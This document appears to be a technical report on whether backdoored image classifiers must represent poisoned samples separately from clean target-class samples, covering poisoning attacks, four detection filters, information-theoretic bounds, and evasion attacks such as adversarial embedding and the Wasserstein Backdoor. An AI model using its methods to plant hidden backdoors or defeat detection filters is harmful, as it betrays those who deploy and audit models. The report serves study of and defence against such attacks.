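# Does a working backdoor require latent separation from clean target-class samples?

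## What is latent separation, and why ask whether a backdoor needs it?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it produce an output chosen by an attacker when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. For an image classifier, the trigger might be a small coloured square in one corner, and the chosen output is one of the classes, called the target class. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding a few doctored examples to the training data so that the model learns the rule during ordinary training.

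In 2018 two groups of researchers reported that the hidden layers of backdoored networks represent doctored examples differently from genuine examples of the same class, with the doctored ones forming their own cluster. This is called latent separation, and a family of defences works by finding the extra cluster and deleting it. Those defences have a sound basis if no backdoor can work without the separation, but an attacker may find a way around them if ordinary poisoning merely tends to produce it.

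### A backdoor from 150 images

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 for each of ten classes such as airplane, deer and truck. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran a simple attack on it as a baseline. They stamped a small patch on 150 training images, changed their labels to airplane, and trained a network on the whole set in the usual way. Each of the 150 is a poisoned sample, a training image that carries the trigger (here, the patch) and is labelled as the target class (here, airplane).

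The resulting network classified 91.5% of ordinary test images correctly, against 92.0% for a network trained without poison, so a victim who checked only accuracy would notice almost nothing. When the researchers added the patch to test images that were not airplanes, the network classified 99.9% of these triggered inputs as airplanes. That share is the attack success rate (ASR), and a triggered input's true class is its source class. The poisoned images made up 0.3% of the training set, or about 3% of the images labeled airplane.

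In a classifier of this kind, a feature extractor *f* turns an image *x* into a vector of numbers, *h* = *f*(*x*). A linear layer then turns *h* into one score per class, *w·h* + *b*, where each class has its own weights *w* and offset *b*. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The vector *h* is the latent representation of the image, and the layer that outputs it, the last one before the scores, is the penultimate layer. In the small network here, *h* has 64 entries; in some other common designs it has more than a thousand. Earlier hidden layers also produce representations, and some defences use one of those.

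Latent separation concerns samples that share a label, since any competent network represents trucks and airplanes differently, with or without tampering. A defender who holds the training set sees the labels but does not know which images carry a trigger. So the defender computes *h* for each of the about 5,000 images labeled airplane and checks whether they form one group or two. Latent separation exists when the poisoned samples differ enough from the clean samples of the target class for someone to tell them apart in this way. The same comparison works on a finished model, with triggered inputs in place of poisoned samples.

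### The first observations

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned CIFAR-10 with triggers as small as one recoloured pixel. They plotted 5,000 clean images of a class with 500 poisoned ones, and the two groups overlapped in the raw pixels. In a late hidden layer, the groups' representations still overlapped in length and in projection onto a random direction, but they separated along the direction in which the representations varied most. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised the largest singular value, a measure of spread along that direction, from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. They attribute the separation to training, which amplifies the trigger because the trigger by itself predicts the label.

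In the same month, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reported two clusters in networks for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. The hidden layers mattered here too. With 10% of each digit class poisoned, clustering the raw pixels sorted 58.6% of the images correctly, while clustering the last hidden layer's activations sorted 99.97% correctly.

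Researchers disagree somewhat about where the poisoned group sits. Chen and colleagues found it close to the source class. For example, the network still represents a stop sign with a sticker mostly as a stop sign. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) thought the trigger dominates everything else in the image. When they pasted it on random pictures that belonged to no class, the network classified at least 98.7% of them as the target class. On either account, the poisoned samples are separated from the clean samples of the target class.

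### Four filters for training data

**Spectral signatures**, the method of Tran and colleagues, checks each label separately. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, computes the representations of all images with a given label, and subtracts their mean. A singular value decomposition then gives *v*, the direction of greatest variance. Each image's outlier score is the square of its centred representation's projection on *v*. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, and retrains from scratch on the rest. This works because poisoned samples far from the clean ones add variance along the line between the two groups, which pulls *v* towards that line. Tran and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for separating the groups. Let ε be the poisoned fraction and let σ² bound the variance of each group in every direction. If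 the squared distance between the group means is at least 6σ²/ε, some threshold on the projection misclassifies less than a fraction ε of either group. With 150 poisoned samples among 5,150, the means must be about 14σ apart to meet this condition. Tran and colleagues did not try to tighten the constant, and in practice the filter did well. With 250 poisoned samples, it missed none in half of the runs and 57 in the worst.

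**Activation clustering**, from Chen and colleagues, reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, then splits each label's samples into two groups with k-means. K-means returns two groups even when no samples are poisoned, so the defender needs a second step to judge them. One option is to compare the groups' sizes, since clean classes split roughly in half, 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15. Chen and colleagues found it most reliable to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean samples the label they already have, but it mostly assigns poisoned samples to their source class because it has never learned the trigger.

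**SCAn**, from Tang and colleagues, looks for poisoned classes by comparing each class with the others. They built it after devising an attack that mixed poisoned and clean samples together in a two-dimensional projection and defeated activation clustering. SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity shared by the whole class and a variation, such as pose or lighting, that it assumes follows the same distribution in every class. It can estimate that distribution from a small set of verified clean images, as little as 0.3% of the data in one test. It then fits two models to each class, one with a single identity and one with two, and flags the class if the ratio of their likelihoods is far above the median across classes. Knowing the normal variation helps because even a small gap is suspicious in a direction where members of a class rarely differ. Against the new attack in a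 traffic-sign task, with thresholds that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering also flagged 77.5% of the clean classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15%.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses a weakness in spectral signatures. The direction separating the poison is often one in which the clean data vary little, so the direction of greatest variance misses it. SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions, then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with robust statistics, which tolerate a minority of corrupted points. It then rescales the data so that the clean part varies equally in all directions (whitening). Points that still stand out are probably poison. The final score comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) and penalises points that inflate the variance in any direction,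 whereas the older score measures only one direction. In a test with a one-pixel trigger and 250 poisoned images, the backdoor worked on 89% of triggered inputs without a defence, on 88% after spectral signatures and retraining, and on 0.1% after SPECTRE. With 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures raised the success rate from 63% to 83%, because the filter removed clean images and left the poison in.

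Qi and colleagues ran all four filters against six existing attacks, each with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10. They measured the elimination rate, the percentage of poisoned samples that a filter finds and removes.

| Attack | ASR without defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNet) | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
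| Faint overlay of another picture (Blend) | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| Trigger that varies with the image (ISSBA) | 95.3 | 63.5 | 0.0 | 91.8 | 100.0 |
| Trigger that varies with the image (Dynamic) | 97.5 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| Poisoned images keep a correct label (CL) | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| Trigger for one source class only (TaCT) | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

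The figures are averages over three runs, and values near 33 and 67 look like the result of a filter catching everything in one or two runs and nothing in the others. For the overlay attack, two filters found none of the poisoned samples, but SPECTRE found nearly all of them. The poisoned samples were separated from the clean ones even though two filters missed them, so a filter's failure to find poisoned samples is weak evidence that the groups have merged.

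### Two measures of separation

Researchers also report separation as a silhouette score, a single number between −1 and 1. For each sample, *a* is the mean distance to the rest of its own group and *b* is the mean distance to the other group. The sample's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the score of the whole set is the average. For example, if two clean samples lie at 0 and 2 on a line and two poisoned ones lie at 9 and 11, the sample at 0 has *a* = 2 and *b* = 10, which gives 0.8. The average over all four is about 0.78. If the poisoned samples move to 1 and 3, so that the groups overlap, the average falls to −0.25.

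The scores reported by Qi and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are not comparable. Qi and colleagues computed the score on the true groups of poisoned and clean samples, and got 0.26 for the overlay attack and 0.47 for the patch. Chen and colleagues computed it on the groups that k-means returns, because a defender does not know the true ones. A low score can also occur when poisoned and clean samples are easy to separate. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, one traffic-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison, yet clustering identified its poisoned samples with 100% accuracy. The score averages over distances computed across all directions, and a gap along one direction with little variation barely changes those distances.

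The adjusted Rand index measures how well a clustering matches the true grouping. The plain Rand index is the share of sample pairs that both groupings put together or both put apart. It can give bad clusterings high scores when one group is much larger than the other, so the adjusted version subtracts the agreement expected by chance and rescales: (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). Suppose there are eight clean samples and two poisoned ones, and a clustering separates one sample from the other nine. If that sample is poisoned, the plain index is 0.80 and the adjusted index is 0.52. If it is clean, the plain index is still 0.53, but the adjusted index is −0.13. A perfect split scores 1, and random splits average 0. In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri (2019) measured values between 0.979 and 0.998 for ordinary backdoored networks, which indicates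 nearly perfect separation.

### Usual, exploitable, necessary

Discussions of latent separation tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

There is good evidence that separation is *usual*. Qi and colleagues saw it in plots of nine attacks, including all six in the table. But some attacks are exceptions even though nobody designed them to avoid separation. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), clustering works poorly against a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that do not show the trigger. For most pairs of classes, spectral signatures found none of these images, even when the poisoned class was known.

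Whether a defender can exploit separation depends on the filter as well as the network, as the gap between spectral signatures and SPECTRE shows. People are still working on this engineering question. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the 2018 spectral signatures method to models of program code, and *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) still uses that method as a test a new attack should pass.

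The claim that separation is *necessary* is much stronger, because it means that no network can have a working backdoor without it. One good counterexample would refute this claim, however many examples of separation we find. Chen and colleagues came close to saying that separation is necessary. They argued that poisoned samples resemble their source class, and that a network which still tells source from target must "by necessity" represent the two differently. Tran and colleagues were more cautious. They called the signature "a certain barrier" for attackers, who would have to show that training never creates it. This report asks whether separation is necessary, and the answer depends on what the attacker can do.

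### Two kinds of attacker

A poison-only attacker can alter part of the training data and nothing else. This could be a dishonest crowdworker or someone who uploads doctored pictures for a company to scrape. All four filters assume this kind of attacker. The victim chooses the network and trains it, so the attacker can influence the representations only indirectly, through training examples. Chen and colleagues thought this was a serious handicap, because the poisoned samples would have to end up looking like the target class whatever architecture and settings the victim picked.

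A training-control attacker trains the model and then hands it over, as a contractor or someone who posts a model for download might. This attacker can change the loss, the quantity that training minimises, to help conceal the backdoor. Tan and Shokri add a second term to the ordinary classification loss, and this term grows when the representations of clean and triggered inputs differ. They used it to get past several defences. Qi and colleagues later got past all four filters on CIFAR-10 with poisoned data alone.

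If an attacker who controls training succeeded, that would show that a network can have a working backdoor without latent separation. It would not show whether ordinary training on poisoned data ever produces such a network, which is what a defender who filters scraped images needs to know.

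## What must a backdoored network tell apart, and at which layer?

A working backdoor needs only near-normal accuracy on clean inputs and a high ASR. Neither condition explicitly requires any difference between a triggered input and a clean member of the target class, and a short calculation shows that the two together do not imply one. The calculation is elementary reasoning from the definitions, not a published result about backdoors.

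### A bound on the attack success rate

Let *P* be the distribution of penultimate-layer representations of triggered inputs, *Q* that of clean inputs from the target class, and *S* that of clean inputs from the source classes. The final linear layer computes its scores only from the representation *h*, so it divides the latent space into one region per class. Let *A* be the target class's region. The ASR is *P*(*A*), the probability that a triggered input's representation lands in *A*. The target class's clean recall is *Q*(*A*), the share of its clean inputs that the network classifies correctly.

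The total variation distance TV(*P*, *Q*) is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. Landing in *A* is one such event, so

|ASR − recall| = |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

If the network recognises 95% of clean airplanes and the distance between triggered inputs and clean airplanes is 0.10, the ASR is at least 85%. If the distance is zero, the ASR is exactly 95%. Complete blending therefore guarantees a successful attack whenever the network is good at recognising the target class.

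The distance also limits how well anyone can detect the trigger from the representation. If a representation is equally likely to come from *P* or *Q*, the best possible guess about its origin is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. At a distance of 0.10 this is 55%, barely better than chance. Even a detector with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of both distributions can't exceed this limit, and a real defender may do worse.

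*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies the same inequality to fairness. When a classifier makes decisions about two groups of people from a learned representation, the groups' rates of favourable decisions can differ by at most the total variation distance between the groups' representations. Replacing the two groups with triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs gives the bound above.

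The bound limits the ASR from above as well as from below. In the patch attack on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 99.9%, while the network classified 91.5% of clean test images correctly. If its recall for airplanes was near that average, *P* and *Q* were at least 0.08 apart. Complete blending would have lowered the ASR by about eight percentage points, because the network would have missed triggered trucks as often as it misses real airplanes. The ASR drops by more than this in some attacks built to blend in, but if it is far below the recall, the triggered inputs have not blended in completely.

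*P* describes triggered inputs at test time, but defenders who filter training data examine poisoned samples, which need not carry the same trigger. Qi and colleagues, for example, put weakened triggers in the training data and used the full trigger only at test time. When the triggers differ, the poisoned samples could blend in perfectly without guaranteeing anything about the ASR, and the triggered inputs could still stand out.

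### High success does not imply blending

The inequality gives no upper limit on the distance, and a backdoor can work perfectly with complete separation or with none. For example, a network might represent each image as a single number and choose "airplane" whenever that number is positive. If clean airplanes fall between 4 and 6 and triggered trucks between 40 and 60, the recall and the ASR are both 100%, and the distance between the groups is 1, which means complete separation.

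Adding two layers to the end of any backdoored network converts it into a version without separation. The first replaces the representation with a list of ten numbers, a one for the predicted class and zeros for the rest, and the second is a linear layer that outputs the same prediction from that list. If the ASR is 99% and the recall is 95%, then 99% of triggered inputs and 95% of clean airplanes have exactly the same representation in the new penultimate layer, so the total variation distance between the two groups' representations is at most 0.05.

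*Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) contains the two-class version of this construction. For any yes-or-no classifier, there is a two-valued representation in which the distance between the groups is at most the gap between their decision rates.

The construction refutes the literal claim that every working backdoor has latent separation in the penultimate layer. But a defender who knew about the extra layer would find the same clusters in the layer before it, and the construction also requires an attacker who chooses the architecture. The more interesting questions are how early in a network the two groups can merge, and whether they do so in a realistically trained network.

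### The separation that is necessary

Apply the same inequality to triggered inputs and clean source-class inputs. The network should send triggered trucks to the airplane region and keep clean trucks out of it. If *S*(*A*) is the share of clean source inputs that it wrongly calls airplanes, then

TV(*P*, *S*) ≥ ASR − *S*(*A*).

With an ASR of 99% and an error share of 1%, the distance must be at least 0.98. A backdoor therefore requires separation in the penultimate layer between triggered inputs and clean inputs from their original classes. We call this source-side separation, and we call the gap between triggered inputs and clean target-class inputs target-side separation. The four filters described earlier test for target-side separation.

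The patch attack shows how strong the requirement is. The network misclassified 8.5% of clean test images. Nine-tenths of the test images are not airplanes, so even if every error had been a non-airplane classified as an airplane, the errors would have amounted to 9.4% of the non-airplanes. The ASR was 99.9%, so the source-side distance was at least 0.90.

A backdoored network must distinguish clean trucks from clean airplanes, and it must also distinguish triggered trucks from clean trucks, or the attack fails. Once it has distinguished a triggered truck from clean trucks, it can represent it in the same way as an airplane. Chen and colleagues overlook this possibility when they argue that a network which distinguishes trucks from airplanes must also represent triggered trucks differently from airplanes.

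Their observation that poisoned samples lie near the source class can still be correct. Total variation distance measures how much two groups overlap, not how far apart they are. Triggered trucks could lie close to the clean trucks, just across the decision boundary, and have almost no overlap with them.

A defence can use the source-side gap directly. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) estimates the change that a trigger causes in an image's representation, because a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure it. For each class, the method computes the shortest single vector that would send every clean image in a small reference set to that class when added to the image's representation. Training on triggered images tends to pull the target class's boundary towards the clean data,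 so the vector for that class should be unusually short.

They tested this on six attacks on CIFAR-10. The vector for the attacked class was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations shorter than the average over classes, and the next shortest was never more than 0.55 standard deviations below average. They then fine-tuned each network to give the correct answer even when the vector was added. The average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. The procedure does not depend on finding two clusters among images labelled airplane. But a backdoor does not by definition require a short vector, so an attacker might be able to lengthen it.

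### How the distances change from layer to layer

At the input, triggered images and clean airplanes are very different. If the trigger is a patch that never occurs in ordinary photographs, a test for the patch separates them perfectly. If the trigger is faint, the content of the picture still separates them. For example, if a classifier trained without poison recognises 92% of airplanes and mistakes 1% of triggered images for airplanes, the two groups are at least 0.91 apart.

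Processing cannot increase this distance, a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Suppose a layer computes its output from the previous layer's output by a fixed rule. Any region *B* of the later layer then corresponds to the set of all earlier-layer representations that the rule sends into *B*, and both have the same probability under each distribution. So for any test on the later layer, there is an equally good test on the earlier one. In networks with skip connections, which carry information around a layer, the argument holds for the combined output after the connection rejoins.

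The target-side distance starts near 1 and can fall at any layer, but it cannot recover once it has fallen. The source-side distance must still be large at the penultimate layer, so it must be at least as large at every earlier layer. The possible values below are for a network that has an ASR of 99% and a recall of 95%, and sends 1% of clean source inputs to the target class.

| Stage | Triggered vs clean target-class inputs | Triggered vs clean source-class inputs |
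|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | Close to 1 | At least 0.98 |
| Hidden layers | From 0.04 to 1, never rising with depth | At least 0.98 |
| Predicted class | From 0.04 to 0.05 | At least 0.98 |

Every successfully backdoored network merges triggered inputs with the target class by the time it outputs a prediction. Much of this merging usually happens in the last step, after the layer that defenders inspect, but the argument doesn't rule out earlier merging.

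Measurements inside real networks seem at first to contradict the inequality. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, ran six attacks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs. At each layer they averaged the representations of clean target-class images, then used cosine similarity to measure the angle between this average and the representations of other images. The gap between clean and triggered images grew with depth, peaked at a layer in the second half of the network, and then shrank as the representations of triggered images turned towards the target class. For a patch attack on GTSRB, the two groups had similar values at the last layer of the feature extractor.

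The gap in cosine similarity can grow across layers even though total variation distance never does. Cosine similarity to an average is only one way to tell two sets of samples apart, whereas total variation distance measures how well the best possible test could do. Changing a single pixel may make two sets of images perfectly distinguishable while barely changing the angle between them. Later layers add no information, but they can amplify that small difference until a crude measure such as cosine similarity detects it.

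The choice of layer matters to defenders because practical tests are crude. Jebreel and colleagues built a detector from the layer where clean images turn most sharply towards their class and the two layers before it. On GTSRB, it caught nearly all triggered images on average across six attacks, with 5.9% false alarms. Activation clustering caught 24.7%, with 12.3% false alarms.

One theory seems to make separation a condition of success. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) studies triggers that add the same vector to every input. It proves that success depends on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the vector, and the distribution of the clean data. The best direction is the one in which clean data thin out fastest, because it puts triggered inputs where clean ones are rare. If the clean data do not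 vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small and still succeed.

Their result concerns the space in which the learner receives its data, which the theory takes as given, whether it is the pixels or the output of a feature extractor. In that space, triggered inputs must lie apart from clean inputs with a different label, because a learner cannot fit two conflicting labels at the same point. In a deep network, triggered and clean images already differ at the input, and the network learns its later layers during training. It can use that difference in its early layers, then remove the separation between triggered images and clean target-class images in later ones.

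### Nine directions out of 64

Separation in the penultimate layer is possible without being necessary, and counting dimensions shows how much room there is for it. To choose class *t*, the final layer needs the score of *t* to exceed the score of every other class *j*:

(*w*ₜ − *w*ⱼ)·*h* + (*b*ₜ − *b*ⱼ) > 0.

With ten classes there are nine such inequalities, and each depends on *h* along a single direction. In the small CIFAR-10 network *h* has 64 dimensions, so at most nine independent directions affect the decision, and *h* can move along at least 55 others without changing it.

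Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, make a similar count for the scores themselves. A layer that turns *K* numbers into a smaller number *M* has a null space, the set of directions in which its input can change without changing its output. This space has dimension *K* − *M*, which is 54 for 64 inputs and ten outputs. One more direction raises all ten scores equally, so it doesn't change their order. In one demonstration, they added strong noise from a null space to a picture, and the network's output stayed the same.

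Someone who inspects the representation can still see movement in these directions. Cook and colleagues use it to detect inputs from classes the network never saw in training, and *NECO* (2023), another method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, relies on the same fact. A backdoor's target-side separation could lie entirely within the 55 directions, where it would contribute nothing to the ASR but a filter could still find it.

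Training does little to remove such a gap. The usual classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to *h* is the sum over classes of (*p*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the probability given to class *j*, and *y*ⱼ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The coefficients add up to zero, so the gradient is a combination of differences between weight vectors and lies within the nine directions. The loss therefore does not directly move a representation in the other 55, either towards the clean airplanes or away from them. It can still do so indirectly, because all images share the network's weights and an update made for one image moves the representations of others.

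Even within the nine directions, the pull is weak once the network classifies an image confidently. If a clean airplane's airplane score exceeds each of the nine other scores by 10, its loss is about 0.0004. If a triggered truck's airplane score exceeds the others by 20, its loss is about 0.00000002. The truck may be far from the airplane in the latent space, but moving either one could reduce the loss only negligibly.

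Iwahana and colleagues prove that adding a single vector to the latent representations of a finite set of images can send them all to the target class if the number of classes minus one is below the latent dimension and the weight differences are linearly independent. The small network has ten classes and 64 latent dimensions, so the trigger would only need to add one fixed vector to each representation to produce a backdoor with separation.

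Such a shift would leave trucks and frogs as far apart as before. The triggered inputs would keep the arrangement of the nine source classes in a new location and look nothing like the cluster of clean airplanes. To blend them into that cluster, the network would also have to erase the differences between trucks and frogs and reproduce the natural variation among airplanes, neither of which the classification loss rewards.

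### Does training merge the groups anyway?

The argument so far describes which networks could exist, but whether training produces a merged one is an empirical question. Neural collapse is a reason to think it might. When training continues after a classifier fits all its training data, the penultimate-layer representations of each class tend to concentrate around the class average. Poisoned trucks are labeled as airplanes, so if collapse were complete, their representations would end up at the same point as those of clean airplanes.

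Granziol (2026) makes this argument in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* and supports it with plots of a deep network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In the two directions of greatest variance, the trigger moved images from all nine other classes into a compact region near the target class. The triggered images were visibly less spread out than the clean ones, but Granziol did not measure how much this difference matters.

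Sharing a centre is not enough to make two groups of representations blend, because a difference in spread could still separate them. Suppose both groups vary equally in all 64 dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with 0.5. The squared distance from the centre then averages 64 in the wider group and 16 in the narrower one, with standard deviations of about 11 and 3. A simple threshold on that distance would sort nearly every point correctly. Real representations vary in fewer directions, so the effect would be smaller.

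Other experiments suggest that poisoning hinders the collapse. In *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) measured the spread within classes relative to the spread between class averages in clean and backdoored networks. On GTSRB, this ratio was 0.16 without poison, 1.35 with 5% poison and 5.06 with 20%. On CIFAR-10, they found no significant difference. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the values in their table hardly changed either: 0.89 without poison, 0.92 with 1% and 0.88 with 5%.

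The GTSRB result is hard to apply to a stealthy attack. Gu and colleagues moved the stated share of every other class into the target class. With 43 classes of equal size, 5% poison would put about two poisoned samples under the target label for every clean one, and 20% would put more than eight. The attacks in the earlier comparison of filters had about three poisoned samples for every hundred clean ones.

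The absence of an effect on the other datasets is not strong evidence of merging. If 150 poisoned samples sit at a distance *D* from the average of 5,000 clean ones, they add only about 0.028*D*² to the variance of their class, and averaging over ten classes reduces that to a tenth. A measure of overall collapse could easily miss a small but distinct cluster.

Qi and colleagues offer two informal reasons why ordinary training usually leaves the groups apart. One is the amplified trigger signal that Tran and colleagues described, which has to override a truck's wheels and cab. The other is that the trigger has little to do with what airplanes look like, so the network can learn it as a separate shortcut. Nothing in particular then pushes the network to represent images alike when it classifies them by unrelated rules. Both explanations are plausible, but they describe what training tends to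 do with the usual loss and the usual kind of poison. An attacker who can change the loss or the poison may get a different result.

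## Can an attacker who controls training remove the separation?

Once a network labels both triggered trucks and clean airplanes as airplanes, the usual classification loss does little to bring their representations together. An attacker who controls training can add a loss term that pulls them together. Researchers have done this mainly through adversarial embedding, which trains the network against a detector, and the Wasserstein Backdoor, which trains the trigger to produce representations like those of clean images.

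### Training against a detector

Tan and Shokri, who developed adversarial embedding, first trained ordinary backdoors into two standard image classifiers, VGG and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. They put a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of 5% of the training images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. They then continued training each network with a much smaller network, the discriminator, attached to the hidden layer that defenders inspect. The discriminator receives a representation *h* and estimates the probability that the input carried the trigger.

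The two networks have opposed objectives. Let *L* be the ordinary classification loss, and let *D* be the discriminator's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Training adjusts the discriminator to minimise *D*, and it adjusts the classifier to minimise

*L* − λ*D*.

Because of the minus sign, the classifier's objective improves whenever the discriminator does worse. The weight λ was between 10 and 50. Suppose the discriminator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, so that *D* is about 0.11. If the classifier changes its representations until that probability drops to 0.5, *D* rises to 0.69. With λ = 10, this lowers the classifier's objective by about 5.9. The confidently recognised airplane in the earlier example had a classification loss of only about 0.0004, so the new term can easily outweigh it.

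Tan and Shokri measured the mixing by splitting the target class with k-means and computing the adjusted Rand index. They also filtered the training data with activation clustering and with spectral signatures, and retrained on what was left.

| Network and data | Rand index, ordinary backdoor | Rand index, adversarial embedding | ASR after clustering filter and retraining | ASR after spectral filter and retraining |
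|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 96.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.182 | 76.4% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.271 | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| VGG, GTSRB | 0.997 | 0.642 | 74.3% | 90.3% |

By this measure, the groups mixed almost completely in one of the four cases, VGG on CIFAR-10. In that case, the network trained against the discriminator for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), compared with 30 in the other three. Shorter training may therefore explain the weaker mixing in those cases, but the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the network or the dataset.

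Thirty epochs were enough to get past both filters. Tan and Shokri needed the 1,000 epochs for a different defence, pruning, which deletes the neurons whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered inputs. Pruning eventually removed the backdoor, but by then the network's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Pruning may be harder to resist because it uses the source-side gap, which a working backdoor has to keep.

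The spectral filter's failure on GTSRB suggests that poisoned and clean images still differed after the blending. In the VGG network, poisoned images made up 46% of the target class, and the filter was set to remove 1.5 times that share, or 69% of the class. If poisoned and clean images had the same distribution of outlier scores, about 31% of the poisoned images would have survived, but 54% did, and they made up about four in five of the images the filter kept. The poisoned images had become less extreme than the clean ones, so a defender could have found many of them by looking at the lowest scores instead of the highest.

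### Success rates after filtering are not the cost of blending

Tan and Shokri measured the attack success rates in the last two columns of the table on new networks, so these rates don't measure how much adversarial embedding reduces attack success. They used the blended network's representations to filter the training data, trained a new network on the remaining images, and tested the trigger on the new network. In the clustering test, they also assumed that the defender would pick the more heavily poisoned cluster to remove.

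The result depends largely on how much poison the filter missed. For VGG on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter missed 1,050 of 2,241 poisoned images. That is plenty for an ordinary backdoor, since Qi and colleagues reached 99.9% attack success with 150 poisoned images on a different network. The tables give no success rate for the blended networks before filtering, so we can't work out how much the blending weakened the attack.

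### A trigger that learns to blend in

Doan, Lao and Li (2021) introduced the Wasserstein Backdoor in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*. Its trigger is faint noise added to an image. A neural network, the generator, computes the noise from the image, so it differs from image to image. The researchers kept the noise below a bound of 0.01 to make it hard to notice.

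The classifier learns from two equally weighted losses, one for labelling clean images correctly and one for labelling triggered images as the target class. The generator learns from the second loss plus a penalty on the distance between clean and triggered representations. Because the classifier's objective has no such penalty, the representations blend through changes to the trigger. Adversarial embedding instead keeps a fixed white square as the trigger and changes the network.

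The penalty uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. If all clean representations are at 0 on a line, the total variation distance is 1 whether the triggered ones are at 10 or at 0.1. The Wasserstein distance is 10 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so training can reduce it by moving the groups closer together even when they don't overlap. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee that the groups are hard to tell apart.

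In one dimension, the Wasserstein distance is the root mean squared difference between the two samples after sorting each and pairing their values in order. If the clean values are 1, 2 and 6 and the triggered values are 3, 4 and 5, the differences are 2, 2 and −1, so the distance is √3, or about 1.7. For representations with many dimensions, the *sliced* Wasserstein distance projects both groups onto many lines and combines the results. Random lines often miss the relevant differences, so a reliable estimate can take thousands of them. Doan and colleagues instead used one line per class, given by that class's weights in the final layer.

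Updating the generator and the classifier in turn gave poor accuracy on clean images for every dataset except MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so Doan and colleagues trained in two stages. In Stage I, they alternated between the two networks, for 50 epochs on the harder datasets. In Stage II, they froze the generator and trained the classifier alone for another 450 epochs. The penalty acts only on the generator, so Stage II did not directly reward blending, but the groups were still close together at the end.

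The attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered inputs on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 classes). Accuracy on clean images was within a percentage point of that of two other attacks with learned or hard-to-notice triggers. The Rand index was 0.0002 for VGG and 0.038 for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and 0.101 for VGG and 0.014 for DenseNet on GTSRB. When the researchers removed only the penalty, plots of the representations showed clearly separate clusters again, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the mixing.

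Doan and colleagues compare these results with figures from Tan and Shokri's clustering test. In their table, they list success rates of 74.3% to 96.2% for adversarial embedding and 99.7% to 99.9% for their own attack, without mentioning that the adversarial embedding rates came from networks retrained on filtered data. This makes adversarial embedding look up to 26 percentage points less successful. In their supplement, they give it different rates, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on GTSRB, and attribute these to Tan and Shokri. Neither figure is in the tables of the 2019 version of Tan and Shokri's paper.

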